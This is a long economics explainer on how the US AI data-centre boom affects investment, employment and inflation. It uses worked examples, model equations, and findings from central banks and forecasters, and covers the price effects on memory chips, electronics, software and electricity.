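### Does the boom reduce other investment?

AI investment would do little for total employment if it only replaced, or "crowded out", other investment. This can happen if data-centre developers hire the electricians and buy the materials that housebuilders need, if they attract money that lenders would have put into housing, or if the extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher.

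The Minneapolis Fed's evidence suggests something like this is happening. Private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, despite the surge in AI, because investment in housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction has weakened. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, said he would have expected an opportunity as good as AI to raise total investment.

Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent in the third quarter, and investment in computers and related equipment grew by 37.4 per cent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Housing investment fell by 3.3 per cent, which Rainey attributed to competition from data centres. Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research had warned in August 2025 that the rush to build data centres could make it harder to build homes (Ma, 2025, *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding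 out’ effect*).

Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS compared countries and reached a different conclusion. They found that business investment has grown faster since late 2023 in countries that scored highly on their index of AI preparedness. Total investment as a share of GDP was also higher in those countries, so the researchers inferred that the business investment had not come at the expense of housing or public projects.

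This comparison is weak evidence about the United States. It divides 32 economies into two groups that differ in many ways besides AI. The difference in total investment also appears mainly among countries that invest little. Data centres could reduce American housing investment even if total investment is higher in the average well-prepared country.

Furman's figures give a rough upper limit on how much AI investment has crowded out other investment in the United States. Private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. This fall of 0.7 points is slightly more than half of the 1.3-point rise in AI-related spending above its trend. Even if AI caused the whole fall, nearly half of the extra AI investment added to total investment. The estimate is rough because the two figures use different starting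 points.

AI probably did not cause all of the 0.7-point fall. About 1 point of the 1.3 went on imported equipment, which uses very few American builders or materials. Only the remaining domestic AI spending, about 0.3 per cent of GDP, competed for workers and materials, and that is too little to explain the whole fall. Higher interest rates could account for some of the rest, but rates were high mainly because of inflation, which had several causes. The Economic Policy Institute blamed earlier weakness in other business investment on uncertainty over tariffs, deportations and the Federal Reserve's independence.

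Some crowding out is likely, especially in housing, but it has probably not cancelled the boom's effect on demand. Crowding out would matter more if AI investment kept growing while the economy was short of workers.

### Who builds a data centre and who stays

A data centre first needs crews to clear the site, pour concrete and put up steel. Electricians then connect the power supply, pipefitters install the cooling, and engineers and technicians test the systems and fit the servers. Machinists also get work in the factories that supply transformers, generators and cooling equipment. AI campuses need more of this specialised work than older data centres because, as Van Nieuwerburgh noted, they use far more power in the same space and need closer integration of computers, cooling and electricity.

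Few of these people stay once the building is finished. A running data centre mainly needs technicians to replace faulty equipment, engineers to look after power and cooling, and security guards. It has no production line, and its customers use it from elsewhere.

We can estimate the number of jobs from Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, which costs $8.2 billion, including about $2.7 billion for land, buildings and power. The rest of the calculation depends on assumptions. Average US pay of $38.10 an hour comes to about $79,000 for a full year. If site workers earn more than average and receive benefits, each might cost $120,000 a year. If 30 per cent of the $2.7 billion pays for their work, the campus provides about 6,800 years of employment, or 2,300 jobs for three years. If 200 people then run it, more than nine in ten of the jobs end with construction.

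With 200 permanent staff, there would be $41 million of capital per worker. A local government that offers tax breaks to attract a data centre may therefore get few lasting jobs in return.

Nationally, construction jobs can last much longer than any single project, because crews can move from one site to the next as long as developers keep starting new campuses. The 183 gigawatts in Van Nieuwerburgh's projection equal 915 of these campuses. On the same assumptions, building them over eight years would employ an average of about 780,000 people on site, or 0.5 per cent of all US jobs. Running them would employ 183,000.

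### Shortages of skilled workers

The data-centre boom can create shortages in some trades while other construction workers have little work. A carpenter who built offices cannot wire a substation, and an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Machinists and power engineers also need long training. When demand for these skills rises quickly, developers have to offer more pay, bring in workers from other regions or wait.

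The buildout shows signs of bottlenecks. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, and the Minneapolis Fed noted that AI projects were driving up the cost of construction inputs. Neither fact shows that workers were in short supply. Late deliveries can also result from a lack of chips, transformers or grid connections.

Data-centre builders should find it easier to hire because other construction is weak. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 per cent after adjusting for costs, according to Furman. Spending on factories fell by 22 per cent, and on offices and warehouses by 13 per cent each. Apart from data centres, only power construction grew much, by 6 per cent, and some of that was probably for data centres. Electricians who would have worked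 on a factory or an office block can usually move to a data centre if one is within reach.

A general shortage of skilled workers would also push up pay across the economy, but pay growth has been slow. Electricians in areas with many data centres may well be earning much more than before, but they are too few to noticeably raise the national average. Most of the pressure is therefore likely confined to particular trades and places.

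November's gains of 8,000 jobs in construction and 13,000 in manufacturing are small enough to be noise. A data-centre boom could explain them, but so could many other things. The link to manufacturing is especially uncertain because foreign factories make most of the servers. The steep fall in factory construction also suggests that firms are adding less production capacity in the United States than a year ago.

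### Can a boom in machines support employment?

The data-centre boom could support employment across the whole economy even though it spends far more on machines than on wages. Its effect on employment depends on how much of a project's budget pays its own builders, how much of the rest reaches other American workers, and whether those workers would otherwise have been unemployed.

By Furman's figures, AI-related spending is 1.3 per cent of GDP above its trend, and a quarter of that stays in the country. If that quarter supports jobs in proportion to its share of GDP, it accounts for about 530,000 of the country's 163.6 million jobs. The number could be higher, because construction tends to need more workers per dollar than the average industry.

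The effect on unemployment is much smaller. Furman estimates that the buildout alone has lowered the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, which means about 170,000 fewer unemployed people. Many of the people who take jobs on data centres leave other jobs or were not looking for work before. Firms can also lengthen working hours instead of hiring, and higher interest rates reduce employment in housing and other industries that depend on borrowing. When the effect of share prices is included, the boom has lowered the number of unemployed people by about 510,000.

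The shrinking labour force does more than AI spending to keep US unemployment low. Without the boom, the unemployment rate in late 2026 would have been about 4.3 per cent instead of 4.0, and 4.3 per cent is still close to most estimates of the longer-run rate.

The boom may nevertheless be large enough to hide some displacement. The hiring shortfall among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI equals 0.3 to 1.8 million jobs, depending on how well payroll data represent the country, and it probably raised unemployment by much less than that. If the boom lowered unemployment by 510,000, it could offset much of that rise. This gives some support to the Federal Reserve officials who thought in July that AI had displaced some workers while the buildout employed others.

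Total national employment can stay steady even though the gains and losses fall on different people. A graduate who cannot find a first job in accounting may live far from any data centre and would need years of training to become an electrician. Share owners' spending creates a wider range of jobs, including in restaurants, shops and health care, but many pay less than the office jobs graduates had hoped for.

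Other research also finds clearer effects from investment than from job displacement so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) described AI's effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, and expected most of the transition to come later. Soto and colleagues concluded that the data fit a "buildout phase" better than the start of broad job losses. Both studies rely mostly on data from before July 2026.

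The boom could not offset job losses on the scale Amodei forecast. The low end of his forecast is 10 per cent unemployment, six points above the November rate. If AI spending stays at 1.6 per cent of GDP above its trend, the level Furman expects by the end of 2026, the buildout alone lowers unemployment by about 0.25 percentage points by the end of 2028. If spending instead grows by a further 0.5 per cent of GDP every year, the reduction is 0.35 points.

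## Why investment can raise prices before it lowers costs

A data centre adds to spending while people are building it, but it adds to supply only when firms use it to produce more or to cut their costs. Until then, spending rises while output stays much the same, so prices tend to rise. Several models from central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reproduce this sequence, but they also show how it could reverse, mainly if people save more because they fear for their jobs or if productivity grows faster than they expected.

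### Spending comes before supply

Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion, takes a year to build, and then lets its customers produce an extra $300 million of goods and services a year. It may well pay for itself over its life. But during construction, builders and suppliers earn $1 billion and spend part of it, while the data centre has not yet added to the goods and services they can buy.

If a country starts more data centres every year, spending can stay ahead of supply for a long time. In this example, construction doubles each year until year 4 and then stays level:

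| Year | Spending on construction | Extra output from finished data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 billion | none |
| 2 | $2.0 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 3 | $4.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 4 | $8.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 5 | $8.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 6 | $8.0 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 7 | $8.0 billion | $9.3 billion |

Supply overtakes construction spending only in year 7, three years after the boom stops growing. The example ignores imports and what people do with the income from the extra output. The United States in late 2026 resembles the first four years of the table, because spending by the four largest firms is up 84 per cent in a year.

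Lenzu (2026) noted in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* that in the third quarter of 2025, the largest US technology firms for the first time spent more on capital investment than they earned from their operations. AI was therefore using resources faster than it was generating returns.

National productivity growth had not picked up by then either. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), it grew by an average of 1.11 per cent a year between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025, below the historical average of 1.23 per cent, and by only 0.32 per cent in the last four quarters of that period. These figures predate the much more capable AI systems of 2026, so they are poor evidence about productivity now. But they show that about three years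 of heavy investment passed without a visible rise in national productivity growth.

### The natural rate of interest

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell explained in *Interest and Prices* (1898) how an investment opportunity can push up prices. Suppose new machinery earns 6 per cent a year and banks lend at 4 per cent. Firms can profit by borrowing to buy machines, so they compete for workers and materials and bid up prices. Wicksell argued that prices keep rising as long as banks lend below the natural rate of interest, which is the rate that would keep prices stable. An invention that raises the return on machinery to 7 per cent therefore has the same effect as a cut in the lending rate to 3 per cent.

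Economists now define the natural rate as the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which spending matches what the economy can produce. If a bank lends at 4 per cent and people expect prices to rise by 3 per cent, the inflation-adjusted rate is 1 per cent. When the natural rate is also 1 per cent, lending at that rate neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If the AI boom raises the natural rate to 2 per cent, the same lending stimulates the economy, even though the central bank has done nothing.

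Some economists use "natural rate of interest" to mean a rate that moves with every boom and recession, and others use it to mean that rate's long-run trend. The Bank of England's *Panel Discussion on Long-term R* separates the two, because a temporary building boom can raise the natural rate for a few years without changing the trend. A temporary rise is enough for the argument that investment can raise prices before it lowers costs.

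Economists can only estimate the natural rate, and the evidence that AI has raised it is thin. Estimates for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and analysts often attribute the rise to government debt and AI. But according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Structural Mismatch in Explanations for the Rise in r∗*, the economists Jens Christensen and Glenn Rudebusch have challenged this explanation. PIMCO found no consistent evidence that interest rates rose in response to AI developments. Rachel (2025) argued that AI investment, government borrowing and a retreat from global trade could raise the natural rate in coming years.

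### Two equations for spending and inflation

Central banks commonly analyse these effects with two equations, one for spending and one for inflation. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, uses them to organise the ways AI can affect prices. Without some extra terms for lending conditions and other shocks, they are

y = yᵉ − (1/σ) × (r − r*)

π = β × πᵉ + κ × y

In the spending equation, y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain, and yᵉ is the gap people expect next year. The inflation-adjusted interest rate is r, and the natural rate is r*. Sigma (σ) measures how reluctant people are to move spending from one year to another, so a high σ means interest rates have little effect on spending.

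In the inflation equation, π (pi) is the number of percentage points by which inflation exceeds the central bank's target, and πᵉ is the excess people expect next year. β (beta) is the weight firms put on the future and is slightly below 1. κ (kappa) is how much inflation rises when output is 1 per cent above its sustainable level.

Suppose the target is 2 per cent, the natural rate is 1 per cent and the central bank's rate is 3 per cent, so the economy is in balance. Then an AI boom raises the natural rate to 2 per cent for one year, and the central bank does not respond. Everyone expects the following year to be normal. With σ at 1, β at 0.99 and κ at 0.2, which are illustrative values, the equations give

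y = 0 − (1/1) × (1 − 2) = 1

π = 0.99 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

Output is 1 per cent above its sustainable level and inflation is 2.2 per cent. This is a small effect, but it grows quickly if people expect the boom to last:

| Central bank's response | Output gap in the first year | Inflation in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Raises its rate to 4 per cent at once | 0 | 2.0% |
| Keeps its rate at 3 per cent during a one-year boom | 1.0% | 2.2% |
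| Keeps its rate at 3 per cent during a two-year boom | 2.2% | 2.6% |

In the two-year boom, people spend more in the first year because they expect a strong second year. They also expect inflation of 2.2 per cent in the second year, which lowers the inflation-adjusted interest rate from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent and encourages borrowing. Firms raise prices early because they expect higher costs.

The central bank's job is harder than it looks in the table, because a rise to 4 per cent removes all the extra inflation only if the bank knows straight away that the natural rate has gone up by one point.

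The simple inflation equation also leaves out changes in firms' costs. Lenzu adds them, and in simplified form the result is

π = β × πᵉ + κ × y + λ × (c − a)

where c is the percentage by which the prices of inputs such as labour, chips and electricity exceed their normal level, a is the same measure for productivity, and λ (lambda) is how strongly costs affect prices. If λ is 0.2, a 1 per cent rise in productivity would cancel the extra inflation in the one-year example. If the boom also made inputs 1 per cent more expensive, inflation would be back at 2.2 per cent. Lenzu concludes that AI lowers inflation in the short run only if it raises productivity by more than it raises input costs.

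AI may also change λ by helping firms adjust their prices more often. In the standard formula, λ is proportional to (1 − θ)(1 − βθ)/θ, where θ (theta) is the share of firms that leave their prices unchanged in a given quarter. If pricing software cuts θ from 75 to 50 per cent, prices respond almost six times as strongly to costs. Higher chip costs and savings on office work would then both reach customers sooner. Lenzu notes that the effect could be weaker if firms use AI to follow their competitors' prices, because their own costs would then matter less.

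### The BIS model

For *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues at the BIS built a much larger model to study when AI raises or lowers inflation.

Households in the model work, spend, save and invest. Firms in each industry buy inputs from other industries and have some power over the prices they charge because their products differ slightly. The government buys goods and transfers money between households. The central bank follows a rule that ties its interest rate to economic conditions, raising it when inflation picks up. Aldasoro and colleagues set the links between industries using US trade data for those industries, and took other values from earlier research.

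Aldasoro and colleagues modeled AI as ten years of faster productivity growth. They divided the gain among industries using an index based on a survey about ten uses of AI, such as image recognition. Respondents judged whether each use was related to each of 52 workplace abilities. An occupation scores highly if it depends on abilities related to many uses of AI, and an industry scores highly if it employs many people in such occupations. Finance and insurance scored near the top, and farming and transport near the bottom.

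Output, consumption and investment all rise, but the path of inflation depends on what people expect. If a household earns $60,000 a year and doesn't know that AI will raise its income to $66,000 in three years, it goes on spending as before. Firms can already produce a little more at lower cost, so supply grows faster than demand, inflation falls, and the central bank cuts its interest rate. As incomes rise, the household spends more and firms invest more, until demand catches up. Inflation then rises moderately, and the central bank raises its rate above where it started.

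If the household expects the raise, it may spend an extra $2,000 now. Other households do the same before firms can produce much more, so inflation rises at once. This spending also takes resources away from investment, which slows output growth at first.

The BIS's *Artificial intelligence and the economy*, published in 2024, considered it more likely that inflation would fall at first, as it had with earlier general-purpose technologies (those that spread through the whole economy, such as electricity). The AI boom has not followed that path so far. In the BIS model, AI raises productivity directly and investment responds, but in practice firms had to build data centres before most of the gains could arrive, which added to demand early. The version of the model in which people expect the gains does not fit perfectly either, because investment is slow to pick up.

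In a July 2026 comparison of countries, Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS described a different order of events, in which AI could push inflation up before productivity gains bring it down. They added that this could happen even if most households don't foresee the gains, because investors who expect AI profits bid up share prices, and the wealth effect can then produce early inflation.

In the BIS model, the industries whose output grows most have the largest falls in prices and hours worked, even when overall inflation is rising.

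### News about future productivity

Economists call a change in beliefs about future productivity a news shock. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan simulated one with the St. Louis Fed's model of the US economy. In the simulation, households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters. The economy can't produce more yet, but households start spending their expected future income and firms invest a little more to prepare.

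What happens next depends on whether the gains arrive and on what the Federal Reserve does:

| Simulation | During the year of waiting | After the year |
|---|---|---|
| The gains arrive and the Fed has raised its rate | Output growth and inflation rise | Inflation falls towards 2 per cent and the Fed can cut its rate |
| The gains arrive and the Fed has kept its rate constant | Output and inflation rise much more | Inflation stays above target |
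| The gains never arrive | Output growth and inflation rise | Output and investment growth drop sharply, but inflation stays high |

Inflation can persist even if AI raises productivity. As productivity rises, so does the return on investment, which raises the natural rate of interest and makes a constant interest rate more stimulative. A central bank that keeps rates low because it expects AI to reduce inflation could therefore prevent inflation from falling.

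St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem accepted in the bank's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that AI could in theory ease inflation and allow lower interest rates. But he warned in May 2026 that it would be "risky to rely on the prospect of higher productivity growth", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

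In the simulation, people know exactly when the productivity gains will come, whereas real forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by years. The simulated gains also don't depend on interest rates. In practice, raising rates to fight the early inflation could slow the construction of data centres and delay the gains.

### When AI replaces workers instead of helping them

*From Servers to Rates* (Melina and Villa, 2025) presents an IMF model that separates computers, software and networks from other capital, estimated on US data from 1980 to mid-2024. In the model, when it becomes easier to turn investment in these technologies into useful equipment, output, employment and inflation rise, much as they would after an ordinary increase in demand. The natural rate of interest falls at first, because households save more, and later rises above its starting point.

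Melina and Villa simulated five years of investment under scenarios ranging from a gradual increase to a boom larger than the dot-com boom. Depending on the scenario, annual growth rises by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, inflation by 0.1 to 0.8 points and the natural rate by up to 0.7 points. An extra 0.8 points of inflation a year would leave prices about 4 per cent higher after five years than they would otherwise have been.

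The interest rate the central bank needs depends on whether the new equipment complements workers or replaces them. If an AI system makes each engineer more valuable, firms compete for engineers, pay rises and households spend more. This raises the natural rate, so the central bank needs a higher interest rate. If the system does the engineer's job, firms buy more equipment but employment and wages grow less, so the same investment calls for a lower interest rate. In the data since 1980, computers and workers have been mild substitutes, but AI could be a closer substitute.

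This makes it harder to forecast inflation from firms' spending on data centres. It also partly supports the link between mass job loss and weak inflation in Citrini's scenario. But Melina and Villa left out any direct effect of AI on total factor productivity, so their model probably understates how much AI could eventually lower costs.

### The productivity J-curve

Once the data centres are running, firms still need time to learn how to use them. As a result, measured productivity dips before it rises, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve.

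Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each process 100 insurance claims a month. The firm buys an AI system and assigns ten employees to clean up the firm's data, test the system and redesign the work. Output falls from 10,000 claims to 9,000 while the wage bill stays the same, so the labour cost per claim rises by 11 per cent. A year later, the ten return to their old jobs and everyone processes 130 claims a month. Output rises to 13,000 claims, and the labour cost per claim is 23 per cent lower than at the start.

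During the first year, the ten employees built something the firm will use for a long time. Official statistics capture little of this kind of investment, so the firm appears less productive than it is. But the higher cost per claim is real, and the firm may pass some of it on to customers. In Lenzu's inflation equation, a is temporarily below zero.

Because of the J-curve, weak early productivity figures could mean either that large gains are coming or that AI is less useful than investors hope. Gains on particular tasks are some evidence for the optimistic reading. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman* that Goldman Sachs had found gains of around 30 per cent on specific tasks at companies that measured them, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity in the whole economy as of March 2026.

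An apparent productivity gain may only reflect higher prices. Most studies of firms measure productivity by revenue, as Lenzu points out. If a shop uses AI to identify customers who will pay 10 per cent more, its revenue per worker rises by 10 per cent, although it sells the same goods at the same cost. A researcher might record this price increase as higher productivity.

### How much AI has added to inflation

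Goldman Sachs expects AI to push US inflation "up then down". In May 2026 its economist Manuel Abecasis estimated that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation over the past year and would add the same amount over the next twelve months. The bank expects AI to lower inflation once productivity gains become widespread, but only until higher wages offset the effect.

Goldman's Megan Peters later estimated that the current effect was about 0.2 points and would reach 0.5 by the end of the year, according to the Star-Telegram. Peters expected an average effect of only 0.1 points in Canada, Australia, Europe, Britain and Japan. Goldman Sachs also said in its midyear outlook that the PCE index exaggerated the effects of AI demand, and that these effects would probably soften. The bank's forecasts for late 2026 therefore differ on whether the effect will grow or shrink.

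Core inflation was 3.3 per cent in October, 1.3 points above 2 per cent. If AI added 0.2 to 0.5 points, it would account for 15 to 38 per cent of that excess. On these figures, AI has made inflation noticeably worse, but most of the excess has other causes.

Extra demand probably explains only part of Goldman's estimate. Furman found that the buildout and the rise in share prices had raised US output by 0.6 per cent. With κ at 0.2, as in the worked example, that would add about 0.12 percentage points to inflation. The rest would have to come from higher prices for scarce inputs such as memory chips, which are the c in the fuller equation. The calculation is rough because κ is uncertain, but it suggests that AI can raise prices even when the economy as a whole is not overheating.

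In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, Abo-Zaid (2026) combined data on patents, investment, AI-related capital and data centres into an index of AI activity, then estimated how much of US inflation moved with it. This amount averaged about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2007 and late 2025, and was larger towards the end of the period. AI patents alone had no statistically significant effect, but measures of investment and capital did. That fits the argument that building AI raises prices before using it lowers them.

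These results show a correlation that may have another cause. The index rose most in the years when the pandemic, energy shocks and tariffs were also raising prices, and statistical adjustments may not fully remove their effects. Abo-Zaid also projected that AI could raise inflation by a percentage point or more over ten years. This projection deserves little confidence, because a central bank would respond to rising inflation, and AI's effect on productivity over the next decade may differ from its effect since 2007.

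His comparison of industries is more informative. After late 2022, producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries highly exposed to AI than in others. But he also cites Borowski and colleagues (2025), who found lower producer-price inflation in European industries that had adopted more AI. Both findings can be right, because an exposed industry may not yet use much AI, and the savings should appear first where firms use it.

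### What could reverse the result

**Growth confined to technology.** Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, observed that technology accounts for about 15 per cent of US output but only 7 per cent of consumption. This matters because in standard models the natural rate depends on how fast people expect their consumption to grow:

r* = ρ + σ × g

Here ρ (rho) measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and g is expected growth in consumption. People who expect to be much better off soon want to borrow against that income, so the interest rate has to be higher to persuade them to wait. Suppose growth in technology speeds up by 4 percentage points a year and nothing else changes. Output growth rises by 0.6 points (15 per cent of 4), but consumption growth rises by only 0.28. With σ at 1, the natural rate also rises by 0.28 points, less than half the 0.6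 points that using output growth would give.

This reduces the effect without reversing it, and Arellano still expects AI to raise the natural rate in the short and medium run. It would also matter less if AI spread into health care, education and other things households buy directly.

Philip Lane of the European Central Bank's executive board argued in *AI and monetary policy* (2026) that demand may grow less if the gains from AI go to owners of capital instead of workers, since owners spend less of each extra dollar.

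The shift in income toward capital owners does little to hold down inflation while the boom lasts, because technology firms are investing their profits and borrowing more. The effect could become much stronger later. Lane described a path in which interest rates are high while investment surges, then fall sharply once capital is abundant and most income goes to owners who save a lot of it.

**Fear of unemployment.** Households that worry about losing their jobs may save more, even if they keep them. US household income after tax is roughly 70 per cent of GDP, so saving an extra 1 per cent of it would cut spending by about 0.7 per cent of GDP. That could cancel the AI boom's boost to demand, which Furman thinks is 0.6 per cent of GDP.

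There is little sign of this happening on a large scale so far. Saving rose in October, but households may have had other reasons. Actual job losses would have a stronger effect. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, argued that the harder it is for displaced workers to move into new kinds of work, the less households spend and the more AI lowers inflation. Low hiring in 2026 makes this more likely.

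AI could also lower inflation soon if productivity rises by more than people expect. If households and investors already count on large gains, they have already spent part of them, and supply will outgrow demand only if the gains exceed those expectations. High share prices suggest that investors expect large gains, though most households may expect much smaller ones.

Aldasoro and colleagues report a median estimate of about 0.5 percentage points a year for AI's effect on total factor productivity. With λ at 0.2, productivity would have to be 1.5 per cent higher than expected to offset the 0.3 points that Goldman thinks AI added to inflation. At the median pace, that would take three years, even if none of the gain were expected. AI has improved so quickly in 2026 that the gains could well arrive sooner, but firms would still have to reorganise their work and pass the savings on to customers.

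## Which prices the buildout has raised

The AI buildout has raised the prices of memory chips, consumer electronics, software, electricity and some building materials. Goldman Sachs estimated in October 2026 that the buildout was adding about 0.45 percentage points to core inflation, which was 3.3 per cent that month. Tariffs probably added slightly less. Total inflation was 3.8 per cent, and energy raised it more than either the buildout or tariffs did.

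### Why some prices rise so much more than others

When demand for a product jumps, its price rises until some buyers drop out or producers supply more. As a rough approximation,

price rise = increase in demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Supply elasticity is the counterpart of demand elasticity: the percentage increase in what producers offer for each 1 per cent rise in price. Suppose demand rises by 20 per cent for cardboard boxes and for memory chips, with these illustrative elasticities:

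| Product | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard boxes | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Memory chips in the first year | 0.1 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Memory chips after new factories open | 1.7 | 0.3 | 10% |

A chip factory already runs day and night, so it can't add a night shift within weeks as a box factory can. It can produce little more until its owner builds another factory. Data-centre developers are also unlikely to stop buying memory when its price rises, because a company that has spent billions on a building won't leave it empty to save money on chips.

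### Memory chips

*Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that economists at JPMorgan Chase expect the cost of some memory chips to rise by as much as 400 per cent between 2024 and the end of 2026. A 400 per cent increase would raise the cost of a $20 chip to $100. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) shows that the price of flash memory, which stores data in phones and USB drives, more than doubled in about a year.

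Factory capacity is limiting supply. Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS noted that AI firms had increased their investment far more than chip makers had. A new memory factory usually takes at least two or three years to build and equip, and chip makers have been cautious because past booms left them with too many factories. Less than 5 per cent of the world's memory capacity is in the United States, so American policy can do little to speed up the expansion. South Korea has about half of the capacity for DRAM, the working memory in computers.

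Export prices suggest that tariffs are not the main cause of higher chip prices for Americans, though they could contribute. Using data from Waugh's *Trade in AI-related products*, Aldasoro and colleagues found that US export prices for goods with high AI content had risen markedly over two years, while those for other goods had fallen or stayed roughly flat. Foreign buyers do not pay US import tariffs on these goods, although American manufacturers may pay tariffs on some of the parts they use.

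Much of the extra money goes abroad, as does much of what developers spend on servers. Five companies earned 43 per cent of South Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 per cent two years earlier.

### Laptops and other electronics

Households buy memory chips mostly as parts of other devices. In June 2026 Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 per cent, and one high-end MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999. Apple blamed data centres' demand for memory and storage. If the memory in that laptop had cost $75 and its price had risen by 400 per cent, the extra cost would match the $300 increase. Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles by $100 to $150, according to 财联社's *首次，美联储将AI投资列为三大通胀主要风险之一* (2026), a Chinese news report.

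Electronics normally get cheaper. The price of video and information-processing equipment fell 6.5 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019 but was up 12.2 per cent through July 2026, according to a Minneapolis Fed study reported in The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026). The study found that AI demand contributed more to this reversal than tariffs did. Fortune (2026) reported that Thomas Carroll of the investment bank Stifel had calculated that 2026 was the first year in 65 in which the prices of technology goods rose faster than wages.

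This reversal raises inflation by more than the increase alone would. If a product makes up 2 per cent of the price index and its price falls by 6.5 per cent a year, it lowers inflation by 0.13 percentage points. If its price then starts rising by 12.2 per cent a year, it adds 0.24 points. The change raises inflation by almost 0.4 points, even if all other prices keep changing at the same rates.

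### Software and how to calculate a contribution

Software shows most clearly how a small item can move the inflation rate. An item's contribution to inflation is roughly its weight, meaning its share of spending, multiplied by its price change. For large price changes, statisticians get a more accurate result with logarithms:

contribution = weight × ln(new price ÷ old price)

"Computer software and accessories" makes up 1.2 per cent of the core PCE index. Its price rose about 20 per cent in the four months between November 2025 and March 2026, an annual rate of 73 per cent. Multiplying the weight by that rate gives a contribution to core inflation of 0.88 percentage points. Using the logarithm of the price change instead gives 0.66 points, about a seventh of the 4.4 per cent annual rate of core inflation over those months. Over the full twelve months the category contributed only 0.1 points,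 because its price fell earlier in the year.

Some of the increase in software prices reflects higher costs. Barbarino and colleagues suggested that businesses' AI use was competing with consumer software for space in data centres, making that software more expensive to run. Easing that competition would require new data centres, which take a year or more to build, and the chips that go into them. Software companies have also raised subscription prices to cover the cost of AI features.

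But the price index had two problems. First, it tracked the wrong products. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the PCE index, measured software prices using a series from the consumer price index (CPI), the country's other main measure of inflation. That series includes flash drives and blank discs, which the PCE category excludes. The 20 best-selling flash drives had risen in price by about 70 per cent since November, so a shortage of memory chips showed up in the index as higher software prices.

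Second, the index did not adjust for improvements in quality. If a $100 program goes up to $110 but becomes 10 per cent more useful, a quality-adjusted index would show no increase. Barbarino and colleagues found that new AI models had improved on standard tests by an average of 39 per cent in four months. They then calculated what would happen if consumer software had improved by a quarter or half as much.

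| Treatment of software prices | Annual rate of increase | Contribution to core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 73% | 0.66 points |
| Without flash drives and blank discs | 52% | 0.50 points |
| Also adjusted for a quarter of AI's improvement | 22% | 0.24 points |
| Also adjusted for half of AI's improvement | 1% | 0.01 points |

The adjustment for flash drives is well founded, though its size depends on an estimated weight. The quality adjustments are much more speculative. Someone who uses a spreadsheet to track household bills gains little when an AI model scores better on a mathematics test, but still pays more for the subscription. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also thought that AI features might explain part of the rise in software prices.

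By the same formula, the same price series added only 0.02 points to core CPI inflation, because software and accessories make up just 0.035 per cent of the core index. CPI weights are based on a survey in which households reported spending an average of about $35 a year on software, apps and portable memory. The PCE index uses what businesses report selling to consumers, which may include software that people buy for work. The weights of other technology products also differ. In May, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI added 0.3 points to core PCE inflation but only 0.1 to core CPI inflation. PIMCO likewise attributed much of the gap between the two measures to the PCE index's larger weights for technology, tariff-affected goods and some services.

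### Electricity

Electricity prices have risen by 6.8 per cent a year since January 2022, twice as fast as the PCE index, according to notes on *Macro Spillover From Energy Demand*, a February 2026 paper by Abecasis and Wei of Goldman Sachs. Data centres cannot explain the whole rise, which began ten months before ChatGPT's release. Natural gas, the main fuel for American power stations, became much more expensive in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

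Fuel prices also affect power bills, independently of data centres. The conflict in the Middle East has disrupted oil shipments and pushed US energy exports to record highs. If foreign buyers take more American gas, US power stations may have to pay more for it.

Grid repairs also raise bills. Utilities are replacing old lines and protecting others from storms and wildfires, and they recover the cost from customers over decades. State regulators decide when a utility can raise its prices and which customers pay. Because they review prices only from time to time, an increase in 2026 may cover work from several years earlier.

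Data centres can raise or lower electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $800 million a year on its grid and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so grid costs come to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A group of data centres then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing lines can carry the extra power, the grid cost falls to 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour and households save money. If the utility needs new lines costing $400 million a year and spreads that cost over all its customers, the grid cost rises to 10 cents. A regulator could prevent that increase by making the data centres pay for the new lines.

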